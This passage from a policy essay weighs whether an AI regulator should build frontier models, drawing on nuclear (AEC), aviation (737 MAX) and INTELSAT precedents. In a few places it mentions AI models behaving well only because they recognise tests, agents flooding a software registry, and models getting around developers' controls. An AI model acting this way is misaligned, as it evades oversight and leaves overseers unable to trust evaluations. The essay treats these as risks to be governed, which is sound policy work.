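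The regulator could use open-weight models instead. In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading ones performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the lag is similar for other abilities, open-weight models would trail closed ones by about 5 to 8 points on Epoch's index, at 14 points a year.

| Model available to the regulator | Time behind the frontier | Points behind |
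|---|---|---|
| A licensee's newest model | None | 0 |
| Open-weight model, short lag | 4 months | 5 |
| Open-weight model, long lag | 7 months | 8 |
| The regulator's own last model, after a year | 12 months | 14 |
| Model trained under the 1% compute cap, with shared methods | 2 years | 28 |

So the regulator's own model would stop being its best option within months, even if no licensee gave the regulator any access. After that, the regulator would gain little from keeping it except historical comparisons.

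Open-weight models may not stay this close, though. AISI cautions that its result does not show whether they will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The regulator could also easily decide that publishing a frontier model's weights was too dangerous to license, which might cut off the supply.

Even a few months can matter a great deal. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest network, while Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed. Two months of average progress would add only about 2 points to Epoch's index, so a small gap in the average can hide a large jump in one dangerous ability. A regulator needs each licensee's new model before release, because one that relied on open-weight models would have learned of this jump too late.

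The staff's knowledge will go out of date at a different rate from the model. Someone who worked on a large training run in 2026 will probably still know in 2028 which questions to ask when a run goes wrong, but may not understand methods developers have invented since. Epoch's index measures models, so the regulator can't use it to estimate how much of its staff's judgement becomes outdated in a year.

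### Getting access without building

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The next month Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools, with access close to an employee's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can publicly state what kind of information it left out and whether it agrees with the reason.

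Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. A regulator could send a larger team if it could recruit one.

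OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, partly to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers. They will see training checkpoints, some of the training data, and records of how staff intervened. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Even so, Apollo's work should be a good test of whether outsiders can learn how training goes wrong without training models of their own.

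The companies still choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

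Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a regulator would want its licences to protect staff who speak to inspectors.

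A regulator with legal powers can examine a model without the developer's invitation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. The Commission trains no frontier models, so its experience over the next few years will be useful evidence on whether a regulator can judge them without a full lab of its own.

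A regulator can use such powers well only if it knows when something has gone wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds gaps in the Act's duty to report serious incidents. The definition may not cover an intrusion that causes no physical damage, and it is unclear how far the duty applies to models that a company uses only internally. The main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face was internal. OpenAI reported that incident to the Commission, but not an earlier one in May, when its agents flooded a software registry. California's law has a higher threshold, since three of its four categories of reportable incident require physical harm.

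LawAI recommends that California require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls, even if no harm results. It also wants officials to be able to compel testimony and examine the systems involved. A regulator that issues licences could make all of this a condition of the licence from the start.

A regulator could also have private bodies do much of the checking. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise several such bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, whereas competing private bodies could try different standards and methods.

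But a developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing on leniency. An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, goes further by requiring outside checks. A licensing regulator could also assign the auditors and pay them from licence fees, so that they would not depend on the goodwill of the companies they audit. The regulator would still need its own staff who could tell a good audit from a bad one.

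### When a regulator depends on the company: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies American airliners but does not build them. It can authorise a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules, and it relied heavily on Boeing's employees when it certified the 737 MAX.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. False sensor readings set MCAS off on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

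In 2019 an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the certification and found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. In 2020 the US House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA.

The FAA needed Boeing to report the change to MCAS, and it needed engineers with enough time and authority to ask what would happen if the sensor failed. Building its own airliner would not have revealed the change. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so having good engineers was not always enough. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its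 behalf.

An AI regulator would struggle more to find such engineers. Aircraft design is a mature subject that universities teach, whereas most people with experience training frontier models would work for the companies the regulator licenses. If it hired only from those companies, its staff might share their former employers' ideas about which risks are normal.

A safety lab could partly solve this by training its own people. Recruits could spend two years breaking and repairing smaller models, then several months as observers on a licensee's training team. They would not gain quite the same experience as someone responsible for a frontier run, but they would see real failures as they happened.

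## Whether a regulator that builds favours its own designs

A regulator that builds frontier models would probably come to favour its own way of building them, even if nobody intended it. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both developed and licensed reactors, is the most complete precedent. Its managers neglected and sometimes suppressed safety research that threatened their programme, though there is much less evidence that they treated rival designs unfairly. Congress gave licensing to a separate agency in 1975, but for decades that agency relied on rules written for one kind of reactor.

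### How honest staff can tilt the rules

People who write a safety test have to imagine the systems it will be used on, and they usually imagine one they know. Suppose the consortium's models write out their plans in a single text, and its testers learn to look for danger there. A licensee's system might instead divide the work among dozens of small agents. It could fail the test because no single text contains the whole plan, or pass too easily because the testers read only one agent's part.

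The choice of unit can matter as much. A limit on training compute alone can favour one design over another, although Hausenloy and colleagues support limits on computing partly because they consider them neutral between architectures, the basic designs of AI systems. Suppose a strict audit applies to any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. The regulator's model uses 0.8 × 10^27 FLOP in training and 0.4 × 10^27 during its first year of use, while a licensee's model uses 1.1 × 10^27 and 0.1 × 10^27. Both use 1.2 × 10^27 in total, but only the licensee's model gets the strict audit. The regulator's staff could easily have chosen training compute as the unit simply because they had always measured their own work that way.

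Staff will also know how their own design fails and what to do about it, so its problems may seem more manageable than those of an unfamiliar design. Familiarity can also make staff more critical, because engineers know the worst faults of what they build. Some of the AEC's sharpest critics were its own safety researchers.

Design standards carry the greatest risk of favouritism, but a regulator can honestly prefer them because they can be easier to check. An inspector might need an afternoon to check that a developer has separated planning from acting in its model, whereas showing that the model will very rarely do harm could take months and still be inconclusive. Performance standards also leave some room for favouritism, because somebody has to decide what to measure and which evidence to accept.

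### An interpretability rule that only one model could pass

Suppose the regulator's model has a separate planning module whose steps the regulator's staff can read. The staff write a rule requiring each developer to identify the internal steps behind at least 90% of a random sample of its model's decisions. The regulator's model scores 94%, while a licensee's model, a single large network trained in the usual way, scores 35% and fails.

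Testers then give each model 100,000 tasks in which it could do something harmful, and each model does so in 20 of them. From that count, the true rate for either model is probably between about 12 and 31 per 100,000. Both models would pass a performance standard that allowed 50 harmful acts per 100,000 tasks, but only the regulator's model passes the interpretability rule.

The regulator could reply that two models with the same measured risk may differ in actual risk. A model might behave well only because it recognised the tests, as AISI feared in its own simulations, and someone who could read its plans would have a better chance of noticing. This is a serious argument for the rule, but the regulator would need evidence that the readable plans are the ones the model follows, and that the licensee has no other way to find hidden misbehaviour.

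### When the preference might be right

A former consortium could start with this kind of preference. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to promote safer architectures and restrict today's "black-box" training, which produces large networks whose workings nobody understands well. They mention two candidates. Cognitive emulations would imitate human-like reasoning so that their limits are predictable, and the Open Agency model would separate a system's picture of the world from its planning and acting. They admit there is little empirical evidence for safer architectures and that neither candidate could compete with a black-box model that had more computing power.

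Miotti, one of the proposal's three authors, was then at Conjecture, a company developing cognitive emulation. This shows how a preference for one design could get into a consortium's founding mandate before anyone has tested the design. Miotti's job doesn't make the idea wrong, since people usually work on what they believe in.

After ten years under that mandate, the consortium would have a lot of evidence about its preferred architecture and very little about black-box models, partly because it had restricted them. When licensees applied to train black-box models, officials could truthfully say that there was little evidence about their safety. The people judging that evidence might also have written the tests, since Miotti suggests that MAGIC could develop evaluations too.

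The preference might still be correct. If one architecture is more dangerous, treating both alike would be a mistake, and a regulator that had worked with both would be well placed to know.

Blind tests on small models with planted flaws could help to show whether the regulator favours its own designs on merit or out of bias. Outside researchers could plant flaws in ten models of each architecture and mix them with ten sound ones. Suppose that reading the models' internal steps reveals nine of the ten flawed models of the regulator's type but only three of the ten flawed black-box models. If the licensees' preferred methods, such as long stress tests, find eight of the ten flawed black-box models with no more false alarms, the regulator should probably accept those methods too. If they also find only three, the regulator has a good reason to be stricter with black-box models.

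The trial would have to be larger before anyone based a rule on it, because finding eight flaws out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. It would also help if officials wrote down beforehand which result would make them change the rule, because if they couldn't think of one, they would probably be defending it out of habit.

The regulator would still have to pay for such experiments and publish results it disliked. The AEC often failed to do this.

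### Who controlled the AEC's safety research

*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) lists three jobs the AEC had under the law: developing and testing nuclear weapons, encouraging industry to use atomic energy, and regulating its safety. In the 1960s power companies began ordering large numbers of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The AEC's priority, however, was the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes.

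The agency did try to separate regulation from development. In 1961 it put the regulatory staff under a separate director who reported to the commissioners, and two years later it moved them to another building. But safety research stayed with the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, under Milton Shaw, who was also responsible for developing the breeder reactor.

The regulatory staff therefore depended on Shaw for the experiments they needed. Walker reports in *Containing the Atom* (1992), another volume of the NRC's history, that the staff asked for a study of reactors that could withstand a meltdown, and that Shaw's division ignored them. The division did not always tell the staff what its research would cost or when it would finish.

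Spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Shaw moved some of the money to breeder safety, which received $7 million in 1970. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) cites reporting in *Science* that between 1965 and 1968 the agency diverted or failed to spend $12 million that Congress had approved for reactor safety research, or 8.5% of the total.

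Walker is more sympathetic to Shaw. The White House budget office refused the increases the AEC requested, and both the commissioners and their overseers in Congress wanted the breeder quickly. The most important safety experiment, a small reactor in Idaho called LOFT, was late partly because the contractor managed it badly, the AEC changed its purpose halfway through, and Shaw insisted on strict quality standards for its parts.

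The dual role probably made the shortage worse. A separate regulator would have faced the same budget office, but it would not have had to choose between research on its licensees' reactors and research on its own breeder.

### The tests that went wrong

If a large pipe breaks in a light-water reactor, an emergency cooling system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In late 1970 researchers in Idaho tested this on a small model. Steam blocked the emergency water, about 90% of which escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core.

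The model was too crude to show that a real plant would fail. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and it had one cooling loop where a commercial plant had two to four. But the computer programs that engineers used to design real cooling systems had not predicted the result.

At about the same time, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were heating fuel rods. Reactor manufacturers believed that the metal tubes around the fuel, known as cladding, would survive up to 2,700°F. The scientists found that cladding could turn brittle after 35 minutes at 1,950°F, and might then shatter. It could also swell by more than 100%, whereas industry tests had suggested a limit of 60%, and the swollen tubes might block the cooling water.

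According to Walker, the AEC tried to keep both sets of results inside the agency until the *Washington Post* reported the Idaho tests in May 1971. The next month, the AEC issued interim criteria that required every plant to show that its cladding would stay below 2,300°F in an accident. Walker concludes that it hurried mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plant applications were under review, some regions were short of electricity, and Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing delays. Most of the regulatory staff, he adds, sincerely thought the criteria were safe enough, but Shaw thought they were too strict.

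That same June, the AEC stopped paying for the Oak Ridge experiments. The laboratory's director of nuclear safety research, William Cottrell, wrote back: "We are astounded at your decision to discontinue this experimental work."

### What the hearings revealed about dissent

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at MIT, challenged the interim criteria, and environmental groups raised them in individual licensing cases. To avoid repeating the argument for every reactor, the AEC held one national hearing from January 1972 to July 1973. It took up 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to *Seventies*, an undated history of reactor safety research.

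The AEC first wanted the hearing to be advisory. It later agreed to base its decision on the record, but it would not let the challengers summon documents or witnesses. It released many internal memos only after the challengers threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

On 7 January 1972 the AEC's outside safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), asked for each plant to be reviewed individually to see whether it met the criteria or needed changes. Three days later the committee, too, declined to appear at the hearing, saying that the public should receive its advice only in written reports representing a consensus. This probably protected its members from pressure, but it also kept their individual doubts out of the hearing. Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's task force on emergency cooling, later admitted under questioning that the three ACRS members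 who knew most about the subject had concerns about the criteria.

The memos and testimony showed that many of the AEC's own experts had doubts. Primack and von Hippel openly side with the challengers, but much of their evidence comes from what those experts wrote and said.

- Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who led a branch that analysed reactor systems, had warned the task force in June 1971 that nobody could predict how the cooling systems would perform with enough assurance to license plants. In January 1972 the AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post.
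- Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, could not personally support its testimony. He said that if one number in the calculations were 20% lower, a difference within the uncertainty of measurement, approved cooling systems might not prevent a meltdown. Hanauer disagreed with him but conceded that Lauben understood the matter better.
- Philip Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge scientist whose work on fuel rods had lost its funding, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his reservations.
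- Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, said that Shaw's division censored his laboratory's reports to avoid having to answer questions from the public. He later lost his post, though officials denied that this was a punishment.

Shaw accepted the word "censoring" and defended the practice, saying that reports should contain facts, not speculation. He testified that the criteria were adequate but could not name any document he had consulted to reach that view.

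In this case, knowing the technology well made people more critical of it. Managers who had a programme to deliver pushed for approval, and tight budgets can't easily explain why they censored reports. So a regulator with a full lab might have very good judges of its own models and still ignore them if the head of the lab controlled their funding and publications.

### The rules of December 1973

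The AEC's final rules, announced in December 1973, lowered the limit on cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, restricted how much of the cladding could react with steam, and prescribed cautious assumptions for companies' calculations. *Seventies* calls the changes to the interim criteria small but important. Earlier that year, the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken light-water safety research away from Shaw's division and pushed for a much larger budget. An agency with a dual role can evidently correct itself, but the AEC did so only after two years of public embarrassment.

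LOFT ran its first nuclear test of a large pipe break in December 1978, about seven years later than its planners had hoped. The experiments indicated that the calculations required by the 1973 rules had erred on the side of caution. Shaw's confidence in emergency cooling may therefore have been closer to the truth than his critics feared, but he did not have the evidence for it at the time, and his division was responsible for getting it.

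### Why Congress split the agency

By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the same agency should not both promote and regulate it, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Congress split the AEC partly for this reason and partly because of the energy crisis. President Nixon wanted a single agency to develop every source of energy, and the AEC's laboratories were the obvious place to start.

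The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report that accompanied the bill, described regulation at the AEC as "weak and undernourished" compared with development. In 1969 regulation received $9 million of the $239 million the agency spent on regulating and developing civilian reactors, or 3.8%. The hearings and the growth of the industry had helped raise that share to 14% by 1974. But the regulatory staff had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC as a whole owned technical facilities worth $9.7 billion.

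The original bill would have kept the regulatory division unchanged under a new name and had it rely on outside researchers. The committee thought this would leave the separation incomplete, so the NRC got its own research office. The committee also extended licensing to some of the government's demonstration reactors so the regulator would learn about new technology earlier.

President Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974. The other agency it created, the Energy Research and Development Administration, became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

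### Rules that outlasted the split

The NRC (2014) credited the split with putting the United States ahead in credible oversight of nuclear power, though the agency is not a neutral judge of its own founding. The split removed the regulator's duty to promote reactors, but nearly all of the NRC's first staff came from the AEC's regulatory division and brought their rules and habits with them.

For years the agency had concentrated on the risk that a large pipe would suddenly break. In 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a series of small equipment failures and operator mistakes. A very similar accident had happened at another plant 18 months earlier, but that reactor was at low power and wasn't seriously damaged. After Three Mile Island, the NRC paid much more attention to small failures and to how people run a plant.

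The cooling rules also show how a performance standard can assume a particular design. A limit on cladding temperature makes sense only for a reactor that has cladding, even if it leaves engineers free to choose how to meet it. Some molten-salt reactors, whose fuel is dissolved in the coolant, have none. Even for light-water reactors, the rule came to name two acceptable kinds of cladding, Zircaloy and ZIRLO, and ZIRLO is a Westinghouse trademark. Power companies that wanted to use M5, a competing alloy from the French company Framatome, had to apply for exemptions.

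Writing rules for light-water reactors was efficient because nearly every commercial reactor in the country was one, and it required no hostility to other designs. An alternative could still be approved under the existing system, as in December 2023, when the NRC gave Kairos Power permission to build Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt. The disadvantage for newcomers was mostly cost and delay, since they had to show which rules applied to them and what should replace the others.

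In January 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules by the end of 2027 that would suit any type of reactor. The NRC published its proposal, known as Part 53, in October 2024, nearly fifty years after the agency opened. Under the proposal, the NRC would judge a reactor mainly by the radiation dose and risk to the public, and let the applicant show how the design stays within the limits. But some developers of small reactors objected to the emphasis on probabilistic risk assessment, a detailed calculation of how likely each kind of accident is, because they thought it was more than a simple design needed. Choosing which evidence to require is difficult even for a regulator with no reactor of its own. The number of exemptions that developers of unusual reactors still need under Part 53 would be a good measure of how well it works.

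This suggests that the rules an AI regulator has already written matter more than when it stops building. If it converted to a safety lab but kept an interpretability rule based on the consortium's architecture, licensees could be applying for exemptions for decades. Expiry dates on inherited rules would help, because officials would have to justify each rule again using evidence from licensees' models.

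### A promoter that approves reactors again

The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's development work, has taken on more of the job of approving reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set up a programme for test reactors outside its national laboratories. The department would authorise these reactors itself, without an NRC licence. The order set a goal for at least three to sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from ten companies.

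These reactors belong to private companies, so the department is not favouring its own design. But it has promised results by a certain date, and a serious problem found in review could make it miss that date. The AEC's commissioners were under similar pressure in June 1971. A reactor that started on time would show that the department can approve a design quickly, but not that the review was thorough.

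The department's judgement could also influence commercial licensing. Another order signed the same day required the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the department or the military had already tested. This makes sense if the NRC uses the test data to reach its own conclusions, but it would be much riskier if the NRC treated the department's approval as a substitute for review.

Later NRC reviews of the same designs could provide a useful comparison. If NRC engineers repeatedly found serious problems that the department had missed, that would be good evidence that promotion had weakened its reviews. If they were free to look properly and found few, the department's speed would look more like efficiency.

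## Whether a regulator that builds treats its licensees unfairly

A regulator with its own frontier models would have a reason to hold back its competitors, and it could do so without refusing anyone a licence. INTELSAT, the satellite monopoly that later became a company, is a useful precedent because its treaty gave it a say over rival systems. It approved nearly all of them, but the United States let private companies compete with INTELSAT only after barring them from international telephone calls, which were INTELSAT's main business.

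### How a regulator can hold back a rival

| Means | Effect on the rival | Honest reason for doing the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Its model loses value while it waits | The tests need more time |
| Costly conditions | It pays for work that the regulator's lab has already done | The conditions make models safer |
| Fees | It has less to spend on research | Inspections cost money |
| Limits on compute | It can't train a model as strong as the regulator's | Larger models may be more dangerous |
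| Use of confidential filings | The regulator's lab learns its methods and plans | Inspectors need to know how a model works |

Delay is probably the most tempting of these, because the rival has no refusal to appeal. Only two months separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, so an extra two months of review could delay a model until the company's next one was ready. Misuse of filings would be the hardest to prove, since researchers at different laboratories often have the same idea at about the same time.

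*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, is the best-known economic account of why a company might want to make its competitors' work more expensive. It compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals go bankrupt and then raises its prices. Predatory pricing is expensive and may fail. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs sell less and the market price goes up. Salop and Scheffman include product standards and government regulations among the ways to do it.

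Suppose the regulator's lab sells 100 units of an AI service at $10 each. Each unit costs it $8, so it makes a profit of $200. The regulator then writes a safety rule that adds $2 to rivals' cost per unit but only $0.50 to its own lab's, because the lab's models nearly comply already. The rivals charge more, and the market price rises to $11. If the lab still sells 100 units, its profit is now $250. Salop and Scheffman show that raising rivals' costs is profitable if the price a company can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. So a rule may be unfair to licensees even if the regulator's own lab also has to pay for it.

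Oliver Williamson's *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (1968) analysed an earlier case, in which large American coal companies had allegedly agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large companies used more machinery and fewer miners, so high wages hurt their smaller competitors more. The large companies needed the union's help, and a company that wants a favourable regulation usually has to persuade a government, but a regulator with a full lab could write the rule itself.

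### A simple licensing model

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that would do the public an amount of harm *H*, and the model's benefits are worth *B*. A neutral regulator approves the model if *pH* is less than *B*. With *H* = 100 and *B* = 10, it approves any model with *p* below 0.10.

Now suppose approving a rival's model would cost the regulator's own lab 3 in lost sales, and that officials care about this loss as much as about the public. They approve the model only if 100*p* is less than 10 − 3, so the cut-off falls to 0.07. If approving the lab's own model would earn it 3, the cut-off for that model rises to 0.13. A model with a *p* of 0.08 would get a licence if the regulator had built it, but not if a competitor had. The regulator would also approve its own model at a *p* of 0.12, although the expected harm of 12 is greater than the benefit of 10.

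If the risks of submitted models were spread evenly between 0 and 0.20, a neutral regulator would approve half of them. The regulator with a stake of 3 would approve 35% of its rivals' models and 65% of its own. Its mistakes would make the public's net benefit about 9% lower than under neutral licensing. With a stake of 6, the net benefit would be 36% lower, because the regulator would make twice as many mistakes and they would be twice as bad on average.

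Customers who switch to a rival presumably prefer its model, so the lab's lost sales should not count as a harm to the public unless the lab's profits pay for safety research that nobody else would do. Officials may also care much less about the lab than the example assumes. If they gave its interests a third of the weight, the cut-offs would be 0.09 for rivals and 0.11 for the lab.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a bias of this size. An official who wanted to refuse a rival's model could estimate *p* at 0.11 when the evidence pointed to 0.08. Testers would need about 700 independent trials to tell those two values apart reliably, even if *p* were a failure rate they could measure directly. Nobody can release a model 700 times to see how often it causes a disaster, so an official's estimate will always depend partly on judgement.

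### If the laboratory sells nothing

A lab without customers has no sales to lose and gains nothing when the market price rises, so it lacks the motive in Salop and Scheffman's account. This is a strong reason to forbid a full lab from selling its models.

Other motives would remain. The lab's managers would have to justify a budget of perhaps $40 billion a year, which would be difficult if several licensees had better models. Its researchers would want to work on the best model, and some would leave if a licensee had it. The lab would still buy chips, and a limit on licensees' compute would make chips cheaper for it. Officials might also sincerely believe that the world is safer with the regulator in the lead. This may be the hardest motive to correct, because they would not think of it as bias.

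A levy on licensees' revenue would have the opposite effect. If the regulator loses 1 in prestige by approving a licensee's model but gains 2 from the levy, the cut-off rises to 0.11, and the regulator approves some models that it should refuse.

### INTELSAT's say over its competitors

When governments negotiated INTELSAT's permanent agreements between 1969 and 1971, the United States wanted members to use INTELSAT for all their international satellite traffic. A group led by France wanted to allow regional systems. As *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986) explains, the compromise let members set up or use separate international systems if they consulted INTELSAT first.

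Article XIV(d) of the treaty set three tests for the new system. It must not interfere with INTELSAT's radio signals, cause INTELSAT "significant economic harm", or make it harder for members to communicate directly through INTELSAT. The Americans had wanted to protect INTELSAT against any economic harm. *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements* (Hadar, 1991) reports that many other countries wanted the word "substantial", and New Zealand suggested "significant" instead.

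A private company needed its government or its country's investor in INTELSAT to start a consultation for it. COMSAT, the American investor, submitted American proposals together with its foreign counterpart. COMSAT had also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to reject two of the companies that wanted to compete with INTELSAT.

The country proposing the system had to show that it would not cause significant harm. It also had to tell INTELSAT when the system would start, what services it would offer, who would use it and how much traffic it expected. INTELSAT's Director General estimated the economic effect and reported to the Board of Governors, where members' votes depended on how much they had invested. The Board advised the Assembly of Parties, where each government had one vote and a recommendation needed a two-thirds majority. So INTELSAT's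 investors advised on whether a competitor would hurt their investment, but governments decided.

The treaty allowed six months for all this, but Schwartz notes that INTELSAT did not start counting until it had all the information it needed. An AI regulator with a similar deadline could gain time by repeatedly asking for more test results.

The Assembly could only make recommendations. The United States had indicated that it would not consider itself bound by an unfavourable one if it had met its obligations in good faith, while INTELSAT maintained that a government had to explain why it was ignoring a recommendation. Members could take a dispute to binding arbitration, and INTELSAT could in theory expel a member. Schwartz thought it unlikely to expel the United States, because doing so would disrupt the world's communications and damage INTELSAT itself.

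### What counted as significant harm

INTELSAT considered how a new system would affect its costs, charges, plans and members' investments, but it didn't say how large a loss was significant. According to Hadar, a consulting firm that studied the question for INTELSAT couldn't suggest a threshold that would work in every case.

The Director General then proposed firmer criteria, including a limit on the traffic that INTELSAT could lose. The Board considered the proposal in June 1985 but did not adopt it. In an order the following month, parts of which are reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, the FCC explained that the United States opposed rigid numerical tests and preferred to judge each case separately. By then the United States wanted to let private companies in, so it may have found a vague test easier to satisfy than a fixed limit.

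Hadar describes how INTELSAT applied the test to several early systems and to PanAmSat, the first of the private American ones.

| System | What INTELSAT stood to lose | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| MARISAT, an American system for ships (1973) | It could not estimate the loss | It had no firm plans for a service of its own |
| European system (1979) | About $0.5 million of television revenue in 1983 | Land lines would otherwise have carried nearly all the telephone traffic |
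| ARABSAT, owned by Arab states (1980) | $9 million of $3.3 billion in 1983–89, or 0.3% | Land lines would otherwise have carried most of the traffic |
| PanAmSat, between the United States and Peru (1987) | Up to 0.9% of its revenue needs in 1987–92 | PanAmSat would not connect to public telephone networks |

INTELSAT approved all four, but the first three hardly competed with it. INTELSAT either had no similar service or would not have carried most of the traffic anyway, and its members owned or supported all three.

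In 1982 the Europeans asked to extend their system to business communications and more television. The Director General warned they might take a considerable share of INTELSAT's market in Europe, and he did not think the evidence supported a finding of no significant harm. The Assembly approved the plan anyway, which Hadar attributes to strong pressure from the European members. This suggests INTELSAT's management was less willing than its member governments to accept competition, and that a rival did better if powerful governments supported it.

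Small losses could also add up. When Algeria asked to use a Soviet satellite system in 1980, the Director General pointed out that a series of similar requests could cost INTELSAT a lot of revenue. But if INTELSAT had counted the total loss against each applicant, the tenth might have failed mainly because of the revenue lost to the first nine. In 1990 the Board concluded that it was extremely difficult to take cumulative losses into account when judging a single system. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if it thought one more frontier developer was harmless but ten more would start a race.

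### How private companies got in

Five American companies applied to the FCC between March 1983 and May 1984. After President Reagan allowed competing systems in November 1984, the FCC conditionally approved three of the applications in July 1985. It gave the other two companies 30 days to correct technical problems, according to the order reproduced by JAXA. None of the five could launch a satellite until a foreign government had agreed to its use and the United States had consulted INTELSAT.

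The administration also barred the new systems from connecting to public switched networks, which carried ordinary telephone calls and telex messages. The companies could offer television and private networks for large businesses. The FCC enforced the ban so strictly that a business could not pass a call from a private satellite link to the telephone network, even through its own switchboard operator, according to the order reproduced by JAXA.

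The FCC also wrote its own definition of significant harm, which INTELSAT would suffer if its expected long-run revenue covered part of its costs but was too low to pay investors even what they could earn without any risk. Suppose INTELSAT has $1 billion of capital and running costs of $500 million a year, and that investors could earn 14% on investments of similar risk or 8% on risk-free ones. It needs $640 million in revenue to suffer no harm, and the harm becomes significant if revenue falls below $580 million, which is about 9% less. According to Schwartz, one of the applicants, International Satellite, expected to divert just over 3% of INTELSAT's traffic. If revenue fell in proportion, the harm from one such company would not be significant, but the combined harm from four would be.

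INTELSAT first responded by making its test stricter. In September 1985 its Board adopted a much longer list of questions about a proposed system's economic effects. The next month, the Assembly decided to consider the combined effect of several systems. Hadar describes this as the end of the restrictive policy, because INTELSAT gradually relaxed the rules afterwards.

The Assembly approved PanAmSat's service between the United States and Peru in 1987. PanAmSat then needed another consultation for each new country that wanted to use its satellite, and INTELSAT gave favourable findings for about 20 countries over the next few years. In 1988 the Assembly let the Board approve additional countries for a system that INTELSAT had already cleared, so a company no longer had to wait for the Assembly's next meeting.

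In 1990 INTELSAT finally adopted size thresholds. A system that stayed off the public networks would normally need no economic assessment if it used 30 or fewer transponders, the units on a satellite that receive and retransmit signals. PanAmSat's entire satellite had 24. For systems connected to the public networks, the Board could decide alone on anything up to 100 telephone-grade circuits. Larger systems still needed a full assessment. The thresholds made the process easier for small rivals but set no maximum size for large ones.

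INTELSAT later allowed its competitors to offer more services. A State Department official attributed this to American pressure, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996). At that time, the FCC planned to remove its last restrictions on connecting to public networks by January 1997.

### Whether INTELSAT was fair

By 1991 INTELSAT had completed several hundred consultations and found significant economic harm only once, according to Hadar. That case concerned Orion, one of the five American applicants. INTELSAT evidently approved Orion in some form, because it later based its limit of 30 transponders on Orion's system. Many of the consultations were about extensions of existing systems or technical questions, so far fewer involved real competitors, and the record is less impressive than it looks.

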